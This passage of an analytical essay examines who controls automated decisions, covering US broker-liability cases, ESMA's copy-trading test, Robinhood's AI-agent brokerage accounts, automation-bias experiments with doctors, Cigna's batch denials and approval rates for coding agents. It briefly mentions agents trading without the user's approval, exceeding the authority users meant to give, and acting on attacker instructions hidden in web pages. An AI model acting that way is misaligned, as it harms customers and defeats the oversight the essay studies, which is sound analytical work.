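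Like the medical test, this one can count nominal review as real. Under *Follansbee*, an experienced investor who approved every recommendation for a year without reading any of them would probably still control the account, because they could have refused. The Ninth Circuit considered what Follansbee did, but mainly as evidence of what he was capable of doing. One defense of this approach is that a capable adult who chooses not to read should bear the consequences. This defense is weaker when the broker has encouraged the habit, or when recommendations arrive faster than anyone could assess them. Unlike the FDA's guidance, neither *Leib* nor *Follansbee* treats a lack of time as a separate problem.

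### A client who lost $215 million

The Second Circuit's *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co., Inc.* (2002) shows the limits of a broker's duty most clearly. Henryk de Kwiatkowski, an aircraft dealer who declared a net worth of over $100 million, bet on the US dollar in late 1994. His position reached $6.5 billion, so a 1% move against him cost about $65 million. He lost $112 million one day in December and $98 million another day in January. By the time he sold everything in March 1995, his net loss was $215 million.

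De Kwiatkowski approved the trades himself, except for one sale that Bear Stearns made while he was unreachable, as the account agreement allowed. He approved that sale later the same day. But he also received a lot of advice. His broker often called several times a day. The firm's chief economist told him that the dollar was undervalued, and another executive told him he could get out of part of his position "on a dime". In February, two of the firm's futures salesmen published a report that downgraded the dollar's outlook to negative, which de Kwiatkowski said he never received. He argued that Bear Stearns should have given him clearer warnings and advised him to sell sooner.

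A jury found Bear Stearns negligent and awarded him $111.5 million, and the trial judge added $53 million in interest. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that a broker ordinarily has no duty to monitor a nondiscretionary account or to volunteer advice and warnings between trades. It also found too little evidence that Bear Stearns had taken on such a duty, or that it had been negligent in the services it did provide.

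The firm had been watching the account closely for its own protection. Senior managers took over supervision of the account in November 1994, and the firm made de Kwiatkowski post $300 million in collateral. The firm therefore knew how dangerous the position was, but it had no general duty to use that knowledge to protect him. A duty to warn him would have added little to its work. But he was an experienced currency trader who had lost nearly $70 million on the dollar in 1990 and had signed several warnings about the risks. If the jury's award had stood, brokers might have become reluctant to give their customers informal advice.

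Under the decision, according to Paul Weiss (2002), a law firm that represented an industry group on Bear Stearns's side, a broker may owe further duties to a client so incapacitated or vulnerable that the broker effectively takes control of the account. A billionaire's broker can thus give constant advice and owe little between trades, while Mrs. Hecht's broker, who also talked to his client all the time, owed her the full duties of a discretionary manager.

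### When software has the discretion

Robo-advisers use software to manage portfolios. The client typically answers an online questionnaire about goals and risk tolerance. The software then chooses investments and keeps adjusting them without asking the client about each trade. In 2017, SEC staff wrote that robo-advisers are typically registered investment advisers that provide discretionary management.

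The SEC confirmed in 2019 that automated advisers owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as other registered advisers. Some parts of this duty are harder to meet without a person. If a client wants high returns but can't afford to lose anything, a human adviser can ask what the client means, while an automated adviser has to design its questionnaire to detect the contradiction.

The SEC's recent enforcement gives little guidance on how careful an automated manager must be. In March 2026, the SEC settled a case against Ally Invest Advisors, which offers automated portfolios. According to the law firm Stradley, the case rested on the duty to disclose material conflicts of interest rather than on the duty of care. The SEC therefore didn't decide whether the software had chosen suitable investments or what testing and supervision such software needs. Because Ally settled, no court reviewed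 the SEC's findings. Stradley calls the order's explanation of why the conflict mattered to investors brief and mostly conclusory. The firm adds that all but one of the SEC's fiduciary cases under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, have rested on the same duty of disclosure.

In an earlier case, also about disclosure, the SEC charged BlueCrest Capital with failing to tell clients that an algorithm was managing a significant part of their money and doing worse than the firm's human traders (Debevoise, *Agentic AI in Retail Investing*, 2025). Clients need to know this, but a firm could disclose everything about a poor algorithm and still run it carelessly.

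The law firm Debevoise expects regulators to hold registered firms and their professionals responsible for whatever newer AI systems recommend. An adviser who follows the AI blindly risks breaching the duty of care. The firm should be able to explain which information led to a choice and what the alternatives were, and a qualified professional should evaluate the advice before acting on it. But Debevoise also warns that a person may struggle to approve a time-sensitive trade before the opportunity has gone. A discretionary manager avoids the delay of asking the client to approve each trade, but requiring an employee of the firm to check every trade brings the delay back.

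### Where the line is weak

These rules work best when a registered person or firm is responsible for each decision. FINRA's rule requires the customer to name an individual, and ERISA allows only certain kinds of firms to take on a manager's liability. If a pension committee let an unregistered company's AI agent trade the plan's assets, the committee would not get the protection of appointing an investment manager.

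The protections for an ordinary investor who uses such an agent are less clear. Debevoise thinks a company that develops or operates a tool for placing other people's trades could count as a broker, and that a tool that gives investment advice could trigger registration as an adviser. Both depend on the tool's features and how the company earns money. Until a regulator or court decides, customers may not know whether anyone owes them these duties, especially if they connected a general-purpose agent to their brokerage accounts themselves.

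A different weakness of control in fact is that courts find it only after the money has gone. Leib closed his account in 1973 and lost his case in 1978. Follansbee closed his in 1974, and the appeal was not decided until 1982. De Kwiatkowski's litigation ended more than seven years after his last trade. Because the test looks at what really happened, a broker can't easily evade it with paperwork, but neither side can reliably tell who controls the account while the trading is going on.

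The delay also weakens supervision. An account is formally nondiscretionary when the customer approves each trade, so the firm may never apply the order-by-order approval that FINRA requires for discretionary trades. When a customer like Mrs. Hecht approves trades she can't evaluate, there may be no one checking them.

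## Automated trading and the client's approval of each trade

American courts may take years to decide who really controlled a brokerage account, but EU regulators have a simpler test that a firm can apply before the first trade. A firm that executes trades automatically is managing the client's portfolio if the client doesn't have to do anything more before each transaction. If the client must act first, the firm is providing some other service, often investment advice.

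The test comes from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators. It is ESMA's interpretation of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), the EU's main law on investment services, now in its second version, MiFID II.

### A website that trades on signals

ESMA's *MiFID Questions and Answers* (2012) describes a website that lists third parties who issue signals to buy or sell. A client chooses a signal provider and authorizes the website's operator to issue orders. The operator then turns each signal into an order without further action from the client. Because the client chose the provider, the operator could argue that it only passes signals along.

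ESMA decided that the operator was managing portfolios and needed authorization to do so. MiFID defines portfolio management as managing portfolios under mandates from clients "on a discretionary client-by-client basis". In ESMA's view, the defining feature of this service is that the client doesn't have to intervene after agreeing to the mandate. ESMA said the operator exercised discretion by executing the signals automatically. That is an odd use of the word, because a program that copies every signal makes no choices. The rule makes more sense if it depends on whether the client chooses the trades. Here someone else chooses them, and the firm that executes those choices has to answer for them.

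ESMA gave two examples in which the client still makes the decisions. In one, the client must confirm each signal before the operator acts on it. In the other, the client sets detailed parameters for each order, such as buying instrument A when its price on market B reaches level C. The order then executes automatically, but the client has already decided what to buy and when.

Looser limits don't have this effect. A service is still portfolio management if the client sets only the amount to invest or the maximum acceptable loss. A client who invests €5,000 and accepts a loss of up to €1,000 has limited the loss, but hasn't decided whether the money goes into German bonds or a bet against the yen. The SEC is more lenient, since it lets a broker trade within specific parameters set by the customer without becoming an investment adviser.

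### Why an "autocopy" button is a mandate

In copy trading, a client's account repeats the trades of another investor, usually automatically. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading* (2023) applies the 2012 answer to these services. The briefing sets out how ESMA and national regulators expect to supervise firms, but it doesn't bind those regulators.

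According to ESMA, a client who clicks an "autocopy" or "auto-follow" button on a copy trading platform effectively gives the firm a mandate. The click allows the firm to place any number of trades that the client hasn't seen, just as a signed management agreement would, though the client may not think of it as hiring a portfolio manager.

A firm that offers the button must still set out proper terms. ESMA expects the mandate to be precise and clear about matters such as the types of assets and the risks, and expects the firm to keep the copied trades within it. A firm that offers only the button is therefore subject to the portfolio management rules and probably breaches them.

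The briefing also deals with arrangements that give the client some say:

- **A time limit for objecting:** The client can approve, change or cancel a trade, but it goes ahead if the client does nothing before the deadline. This is portfolio management, because the trade doesn't need the client's intervention.
- **Specific instructions:** The client can set a stop-loss or close a position, but trades otherwise execute automatically. This is probably portfolio management too.
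- **Approval in bulk:** The client approves future trades in advance. ESMA compares this to a blank check and doesn't count it as intervening in each transaction.

The first of these resembles the AMA's Level II medical software, which also proceeds unless someone stops it. ESMA doesn't say what happens if a client sees a list of forty specific trades and approves them all with one button. The client could have read the list, so this isn't open-ended approval, but the client hasn't acted separately on each trade either.

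*The Discreet Charm of the Master Account*, an article from the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, answers four of the many arguments operators have used to avoid being classified as managers. Operators point out that the money stays in the client's own account, but that is normal in portfolio management. They say there is no management agreement, but a contract's label doesn't determine what it is. They say clients can leave whenever they like, but so can a conventional manager's clients. They also say the copied trader invests alongside the followers, but many regulated managers do the same. More recently, some have argued that an AI system makes the decisions and can't be a portfolio manager because it isn't human. The firm answers that this makes no difference if trades execute without a further decision by the client.

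### What follows from the classification

A firm that manages portfolios needs authorization for that service, and the classification determines much of what it owes the client. ESMA's briefing distinguishes these services:

| | Portfolio management | Investment advice | Execution of orders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the client does** | Agrees to a mandate | Decides whether to follow each personal recommendation | Gives each order without a personal recommendation from the firm |
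| **What the firm checks** | Whether investments suit the client's knowledge, finances and goals | The same | Usually whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the product |
| **When the client learns the costs** | Before the service starts | Before receiving the advice | Generally before each transaction |
| **What else the client receives** | Periodic reports | A statement before each transaction explaining why the advice is suitable | A warning if the product seems inappropriate |

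The client's click therefore changes less than it seems to, because an adviser has to check suitability just as a manager does. The client loses more protection if the service counts as execution only. That depends on whether anyone has made a personal recommendation as well as on who presses the button. A platform might try to qualify by adding a confirmation button and calling its signals general information. But ESMA considers it "highly unlikely" that a firm is providing only execution if it runs the whole copy trading service and has a direct link to the copied traders.

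Suitability is hard to ensure in copy trading because the person choosing the trades doesn't know the followers' circumstances. A trader with a large income might switch from ordinary shares to leveraged currency bets, and a retired follower's account would copy them. ESMA makes the firm providing portfolio management responsible for preventing this. The firm should choose which traders clients can copy, evaluate their trading, limit what they can trade and stop its systems from automatically copying unsuitable transactions. These precautions matter because many copy trading accounts use contracts for difference, which are often leveraged bets on prices. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, 70–85% of retail accounts trading these contracts lose money, based on the loss rates that licensed European platforms must disclose.

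In April 2025, ESMA extended the test to crypto-assets, which come under a separate EU law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) explains that the two laws define advice and portfolio management similarly, so regulators should interpret the definitions consistently. The 2025 answer covers only which service a firm is providing, and MiCA's rules determine what the firm must do. Britain has left the EU, but its financial regulator also applies the 2012 answer to copy trading in conventional investments, according to the law firm Skadden.

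### Newsletters and mechanical signals in the United States

American courts have instead addressed automated advice by deciding when someone who publishes advice must register with a regulator. The two leading cases involve a newsletter and a computer program.

Christopher Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his company's registration as an adviser because of his criminal convictions. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed him to continue, because the Investment Advisers Act excludes genuine publications from its definition of an adviser. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, the exclusion requires that the advice be impersonal, meaning not tailored to a particular client, that the publisher be disinterested, and that the publication circulate to the public at large. A subscriber has no personal relationship with the publisher and has to judge whether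 the advice suits them.

Kancelaria Skarbiec calls copy trading the structural opposite of Lowe's newsletters, because it produces individual trades in a named client's account and often pays the copied trader according to how much the followers trade. The point about payment is strong, but the one about individual trades is weaker, because every follower may receive the same signal, just as every subscriber received the same newsletter. The main difference is that in copy trading the signal becomes a trade without the follower evaluating it.

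*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) dealt with advice that customers weren't supposed to evaluate. A company run by Anthony Vartuli sold software called Recurrence, which generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. In its marketing, the company told customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, sued for fraud and for failing to register as a commodity trading advisor. Vartuli's side argued that the signals were speech, so requiring registration violated the First Amendment.

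The Second Circuit rejected this defense for Recurrence as the company had marketed it. Customers still had to place the orders, but they were supposed to do so mechanically, much as a machine responds to a command. The court considered it irrelevant that the system triggered trades by using words to instruct a person rather than through code and computer chips.

Mechanical following mattered because the usual reasons for protecting speech assume that listeners will think about it. A newsletter can inform or persuade its readers, and they may disagree with it. If a message consists only of the word "buy" and its recipient has agreed to obey, there is little for free speech law to protect. Because *Lowe* depended on the wording of a statute and *Vartuli* on the Constitution, *Vartuli* doesn't establish that every seller of mechanical signals is an adviser under securities law.

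Under ESMA's test, a customer who followed every Recurrence signal would still be making the decisions, because no trade could happen until they placed an order. The Second Circuit considered whether customers were expected to exercise any judgment, but it relied on how the company sold the software rather than on how individual customers used it. A seller could presumably weaken the case against it by telling customers to think before trading, even if few did.

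### An agent with a brokerage account

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood began letting American customers connect their own AI agents to a separate brokerage account. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information. By September, about 200,000 customers had opened one, and trading in the accounts had exceeded $1.6 billion, according to the comparison site Finder. That averages about $8,000 per customer.

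Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes how a customer links an AI product such as Claude or ChatGPT to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. The agent can then read information about all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but trade only in the separate account. This restriction limits how much the customer can lose through the agent's trades, but under ESMA's test it wouldn't change who is making the decisions.

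Robinhood customers can review each trade first or tell their AI agent to trade without asking. Either way, Robinhood tells them that "all investment decisions are yours" and calls the account self-directed. It doesn't accept responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. On a later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood adds that it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents.

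In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) told customers that if a trade looked wrong, its support team could compare their instructions to the agent with what the agent did. This comparison could help settle a dispute about a misunderstood instruction, but it is less useful when the agent did what the customer asked and chose bad investments.

In September, Robinhood added agents that run inside its own app, so customers no longer have to supply one. Finder reports that these agents ask for approval by default. Robinhood was still introducing its approval feature for outside agents, and some customers didn't have it.

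### The ESMA test with approval on and off

European rules show how much depends on the settings, though they don't govern Robinhood's American accounts. In one of Robinhood's examples, a customer asks an agent to build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry.

With approval on, the agent chooses a company and the customer must confirm the order. This isn't portfolio management under ESMA's test, but it may be investment advice, since the agent can see the customer's holdings and make a recommendation specific to that customer. With approval off, the agent chooses the companies and places the orders. The customer has set a theme and an amount but hasn't decided on any trade, so someone other than the customer appears to be managing the portfolio.

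The result can also change with the customer's instructions. Another of Robinhood's example instructions is to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by at least 2% in a day. That is close to ESMA's example of a client who sets the precise conditions for each order. Even with approval off, the customer has decided what to buy, how much and when. A vaguer request the next day could move the same account from the customer's own direction to management. A regulator would therefore have to check the instructions as well as the approval setting.

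Whether the client's approval is required also depends on where the approval step is. If the broker's system holds every order until the client confirms it, the approval is required. But if the client has only told an outside agent to ask first, the agent could misread the instruction and trade anyway. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool for simulating a stock order, which returns warnings, and another for placing it. An agent could presumably use the second without the first. ESMA's texts don't address approval that is necessary only as long as the software follows instructions. The safer reading is that a request in a prompt doesn't count as required approval, because the agent can still trade without the client's confirmation.

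Turning approval off also affects what the customer sees. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* covers employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so the customer terms may differ. It warned testers that when the agent traded without their involvement, they might not see quotes, disclosures or other information, even if the law required Robinhood to provide it. Testers could schedule tasks to run as often as once a minute, and each task could place several trades. Disabling the agent stopped new instructions but didn't cancel orders Robinhood had already received. A tester who noticed a problem after a few minutes might therefore have had several unwanted trades and no way to reverse them.

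### Who is the manager?

ESMA's test can show that a portfolio is under management without identifying the manager. In the 2012 example, the manager was easy to identify because the website's operator arranged the signals, received the client's mandate and issued the orders. When the customer supplies the agent, different parties may perform these tasks.

Robinhood is one candidate, because it created the connection and executes the orders. Customers choose their own agents, but this doesn't rule Robinhood out, since the clients in ESMA's example also chose their signal providers. However, the operator in that example had authority to turn signals into orders, while Robinhood can argue that it only carries out finished orders from the customer's agent. ESMA's briefing partly supports this argument. When one firm collects signals and automatically sends orders to another, the first is the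 portfolio manager and the second provides only execution.

On that analogy, the manager would be **the AI developer**, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, because it is the only company whose product chooses the trades. But someone who subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot hasn't obviously given its developer a mandate to manage their investments. The developer may not know that a customer has connected a brokerage account, and has probably never assessed which investments would be suitable for them.

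The last possibility is that **the customer** is managing their own money with a tool, so there is no manager to regulate. This is convincing for someone who writes a program to carry out their own strategy, but much less so for someone who types "build me a portfolio" and lets the tool trade unattended. The closest example in ESMA's briefing is a client who sees trades on social media and sends their own orders to a broker, who then probably provides only execution. But that client still decides whether to send each order.

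Robinhood's in-app agents are easier to classify. The employee agreement described the agent as a "first-party experience", with Robinhood providing the tools, the interface and the connection to the account. Anthropic supplied the underlying model during testing. But the agreement also said that the agent wasn't an investment adviser and that the user directed the strategy. Under ESMA's approach, this wording would matter little if trades didn't need the user's approval and the agent was choosing the investments. A European firm offering the same product would probably need authorization as a portfolio manager.

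American law is unsettled on the same point. Lawyers from Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, ask whether the adviser would be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. They expect that the SEC may answer case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation. They add that rules against market manipulation often depend on intent, which is hard to establish if an agent devised the trades. Robinhood's employee agreement dealt with this by making testers responsible for any manipulative trading by the agent, whether or not they intended it. A contract can allocate responsibility between the company and its users, but it doesn't determine what a regulator would have to prove.

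### Questions for the SEC

On June 23, 2026, Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman about these products. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues posed 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. Some of them concern what the SEC had already done:

- Had it consulted the brokers and AI companies before agents began trading?
- Had it given any of them formal approval, an exemption or guidance?
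- Had it required or recommended safeguards, such as limits on funding and order size, trade approvals, logs or a process for disputes?

The members also raise questions that ESMA's test leaves open. They ask when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether the people who provide or control agents must act in the user's best interest. Another question is whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties. If it does, a broker could avoid some duties by letting customers bring software that the broker would have to supervise if it supplied the software itself.

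The remaining questions cover risks that approval of individual trades might not prevent. Agents trained on similar data might all sell at once. An agent might also act on a false rumor, or on instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. A customer who sees only the proposed trade would have trouble detecting either problem. The letter also asks how well particular AI models can comply with securities law, what rules protect customers' data and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

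The members urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, which it withdrew in 2025. By mid-August, two weeks after their deadline, the SEC had not publicly answered the letter.

FINRA has said more about agents but has made no new rules for them. The *GenAI* section of its 2026 oversight report lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as a risk, along with agents that exceed the authority a user meant to give them. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. Its existing rules, including the one that requires a reasonably designed system of supervision, apply whatever technology a firm uses.

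*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a separate article by FINRA executive Ruppert, describes the agents that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore. One type analyzes markets, devises strategies and executes trades with "varying levels of human oversight". Ruppert states that the article creates no new requirements. Both publications focus on agents that firms use in their own business. Neither explains what a broker must do when the agent belongs to the customer, as in the arrangement Robinhood's disclaimers describe.

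### What one click is worth

The main advantage of ESMA's test is that it is easy to apply. A regulator can often classify a service by checking whether an order can go ahead without the client's approval. A firm can do the same while designing the product, and its clients can know which protections they have before they invest, whereas under the American test of control in fact they may find out only in court.

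A firm also can't escape the test by calling its service a social network, stating that the client makes all the decisions, or setting a loss limit. None of these changes whether the client had to act before the trade.

The weakness of ESMA's test is that a client can satisfy it with one click per trade. Suppose an agent proposes 40 trades a day and the client approves each in two seconds. The client spends 80 seconds a day on approvals and legally makes 10,000 investment decisions in a year of 250 trading days. Another client receives the same proposals with 24 hours to object, studies each one and cancels those they dislike. The test classifies the second client's service as portfolio management, even though that client has more influence over the trades.

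A firm that wants to avoid being classified as a manager therefore has a reason to require approval and to make it as easy as possible. Requiring approval still prevents trades while the client is asleep and lets them stop an obvious mistake, such as an order for 1,000 shares instead of 10. If the agent's proposals count as personal recommendations, the firm also has to check that they are suitable. But unlike the FDA's independent review test for clinicians, the test for whether a firm is a manager doesn't require the client to have the time or knowledge to evaluate a trade.

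Regulators could add a condition about how long the client takes to approve a trade without making the test much more complicated. The broker's system can record when it showed the client each proposal and when the client approved it, so a supervisor could find accounts with implausibly fast approvals without interviewing anyone. The records wouldn't show whether a client who waited a minute had spent it reading, and a firm could defeat the check by adding a delay before the approval button works. Courts would still decide whether the client understood the trade.

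## How well people check what AI proposes

A client who approves 40 trades in 80 seconds is still making the decisions under ESMA's test, and software that ranks cancer drugs stays exempt under the FDA's test as long as the oncologist could open the studies behind the ranking. Both rules work best if people who can check a proposal catch a useful share of its mistakes. Since 2025, researchers have measured that share in several experiments, often by showing doctors wrong answers from language models.

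### Doctors with a wrong answer in front of them

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o but didn't have to. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

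*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with planted errors in some cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so if both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large. Roughly 70% of the physicians consulted the model, NEJM Clinician reports. The trial had no comparison group without access to the model, so it shows how much worse physicians did when offered flawed rather than sound advice, but not whether they would have done better without AI.

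Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

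In 48 cases the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But the result matters for the FDA's independent review test, which relies on showing clinicians such evidence. Sources did help overall. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physician raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. A doctor who trusts a well-sourced answer will usually be right, but has little protection against a wrong answer that a genuine source appears to support.

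The FDA argued in 2022 that clinicians accept a single answer more readily than a list, and dropped the claim in 2026. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that claim in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and scans. Some had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output as either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

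When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 25–31% of cases if it had offered a single diagnosis, 30% if it had given step-by-step reasoning, and 63–80% if the wrong answer was at the top of a list. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the percentages come partly from different cases, but they give no reason to treat a list as the safer format.

GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, while the other formats made no statistically significant difference. It isn't clear that the reasoning worked by helping radiologists check GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and the advantage disappeared among cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, still favored step-by-step reasoning.

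Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI by coincidence, because a hard case can mislead both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in some, chosen at random. When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they had seen its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they hadn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore added 17 points, about a third of what the 55.8% alone would imply, and with so few doctors even that difference could be chance. Overall accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with AI. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes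 the assistant.

Doctors may also be slow to notice that an AI system is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as having high or low sensitivity to a drug. All the patients responded equally to the drug, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results.

A crossover trial of AI for reading lung tissue slides had more encouraging results. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists can examine the slide themselves, which should make a wrong answer easier to reject.

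Being able to look at the image doesn't always help people catch the AI's mistakes. In the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings of how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

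These figures don't predict what happens in a clinic, because an AI that is wrong 30% of the time would be a poor product. The difference between experience levels is more informative, because less experienced doctors often have the most to gain from AI but may be the least able to check its advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

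### When the doctor makes the result worse

In most of these experiments, doctors who used AI did better than doctors who didn't, but that doesn't mean they did better than the AI would have done alone.

In a 2024 trial with 50 American physicians, those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Some of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that compares its diagnosis with the clinician's and comments on the differences. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a test of this version with 70 clinicians. The clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and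 82% when it gave a second opinion, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians using it, or slightly better.

Among clinicians who got the AI's opinion after giving their own, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The clinician's opinion also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Reviewers who want a second opinion should probably keep their own out of the prompt.

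In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding people improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

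Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. A doctor reviews them all, fixes 4 of the 10 errors and wrongly overrides 6 of the 90 correct answers. That leaves 88 correct, two fewer than the AI got alone. A doctor who overrides that many correct answers would have to catch 6 of the 10 errors to break even, a higher rate than many reviewers in these experiments achieved.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges, and these cases include information that a doctor would normally have to gather. Neal Khosla also runs a health AI company in which Vinod Khosla has invested, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said physicians have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would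 want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Probably few people would, but their preference doesn't show whether a doctor's review catches more errors than it introduces.

Trials with real patients show smaller effects in both directions. In Kenya, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not significant after adjustment, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Reviewers linked no serious harm to the AI. The University of Birmingham reports in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that clinicians' decisions improved, so better decisions produced no measurable short-term benefit.

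*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes another real-world trial, which looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who hadn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often the doctors would have caught a mistake.

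### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. At the US health insurer Cigna, a system called PxDx picked out claims, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. The doctors refused to pay for 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in 2023. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 refusals took about 10 seconds.

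Cigna had used the system for more than a decade, so this form of nominal review doesn't require advanced AI. Becker's reports in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* that the company called the account a mischaracterization and said PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. A doctor may have little to add when a claim plainly falls outside the rules, but then the signature isn't a medical judgment. California requires insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, and Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds would comply.

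The review times don't show how many of the refusals were wrong. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired a House committee, raised this issue in a letter to Cigna. She noted that a different kind of Cigna decision, refusals to authorize procedures in advance, had a reversal rate of about 80%. If PxDx denials were similar, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023, and in March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed. In 2024 Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told ProPublica that the company tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases and that her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy. Since January 2025, a California law has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, and a physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. The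 law sets no minimum time for the decision, so an insurer and a patient could still argue over whether a one-second signature counts as making it.

### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents have produced far more data on approvals than medicine has. Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer, and until August 2026 it asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the company put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

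Experienced users often stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work) compared with 5% for new users. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

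Anthropic concludes that experienced users are switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though someone who has turned approvals off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean closer attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Anthropic's figures also cover only its own product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

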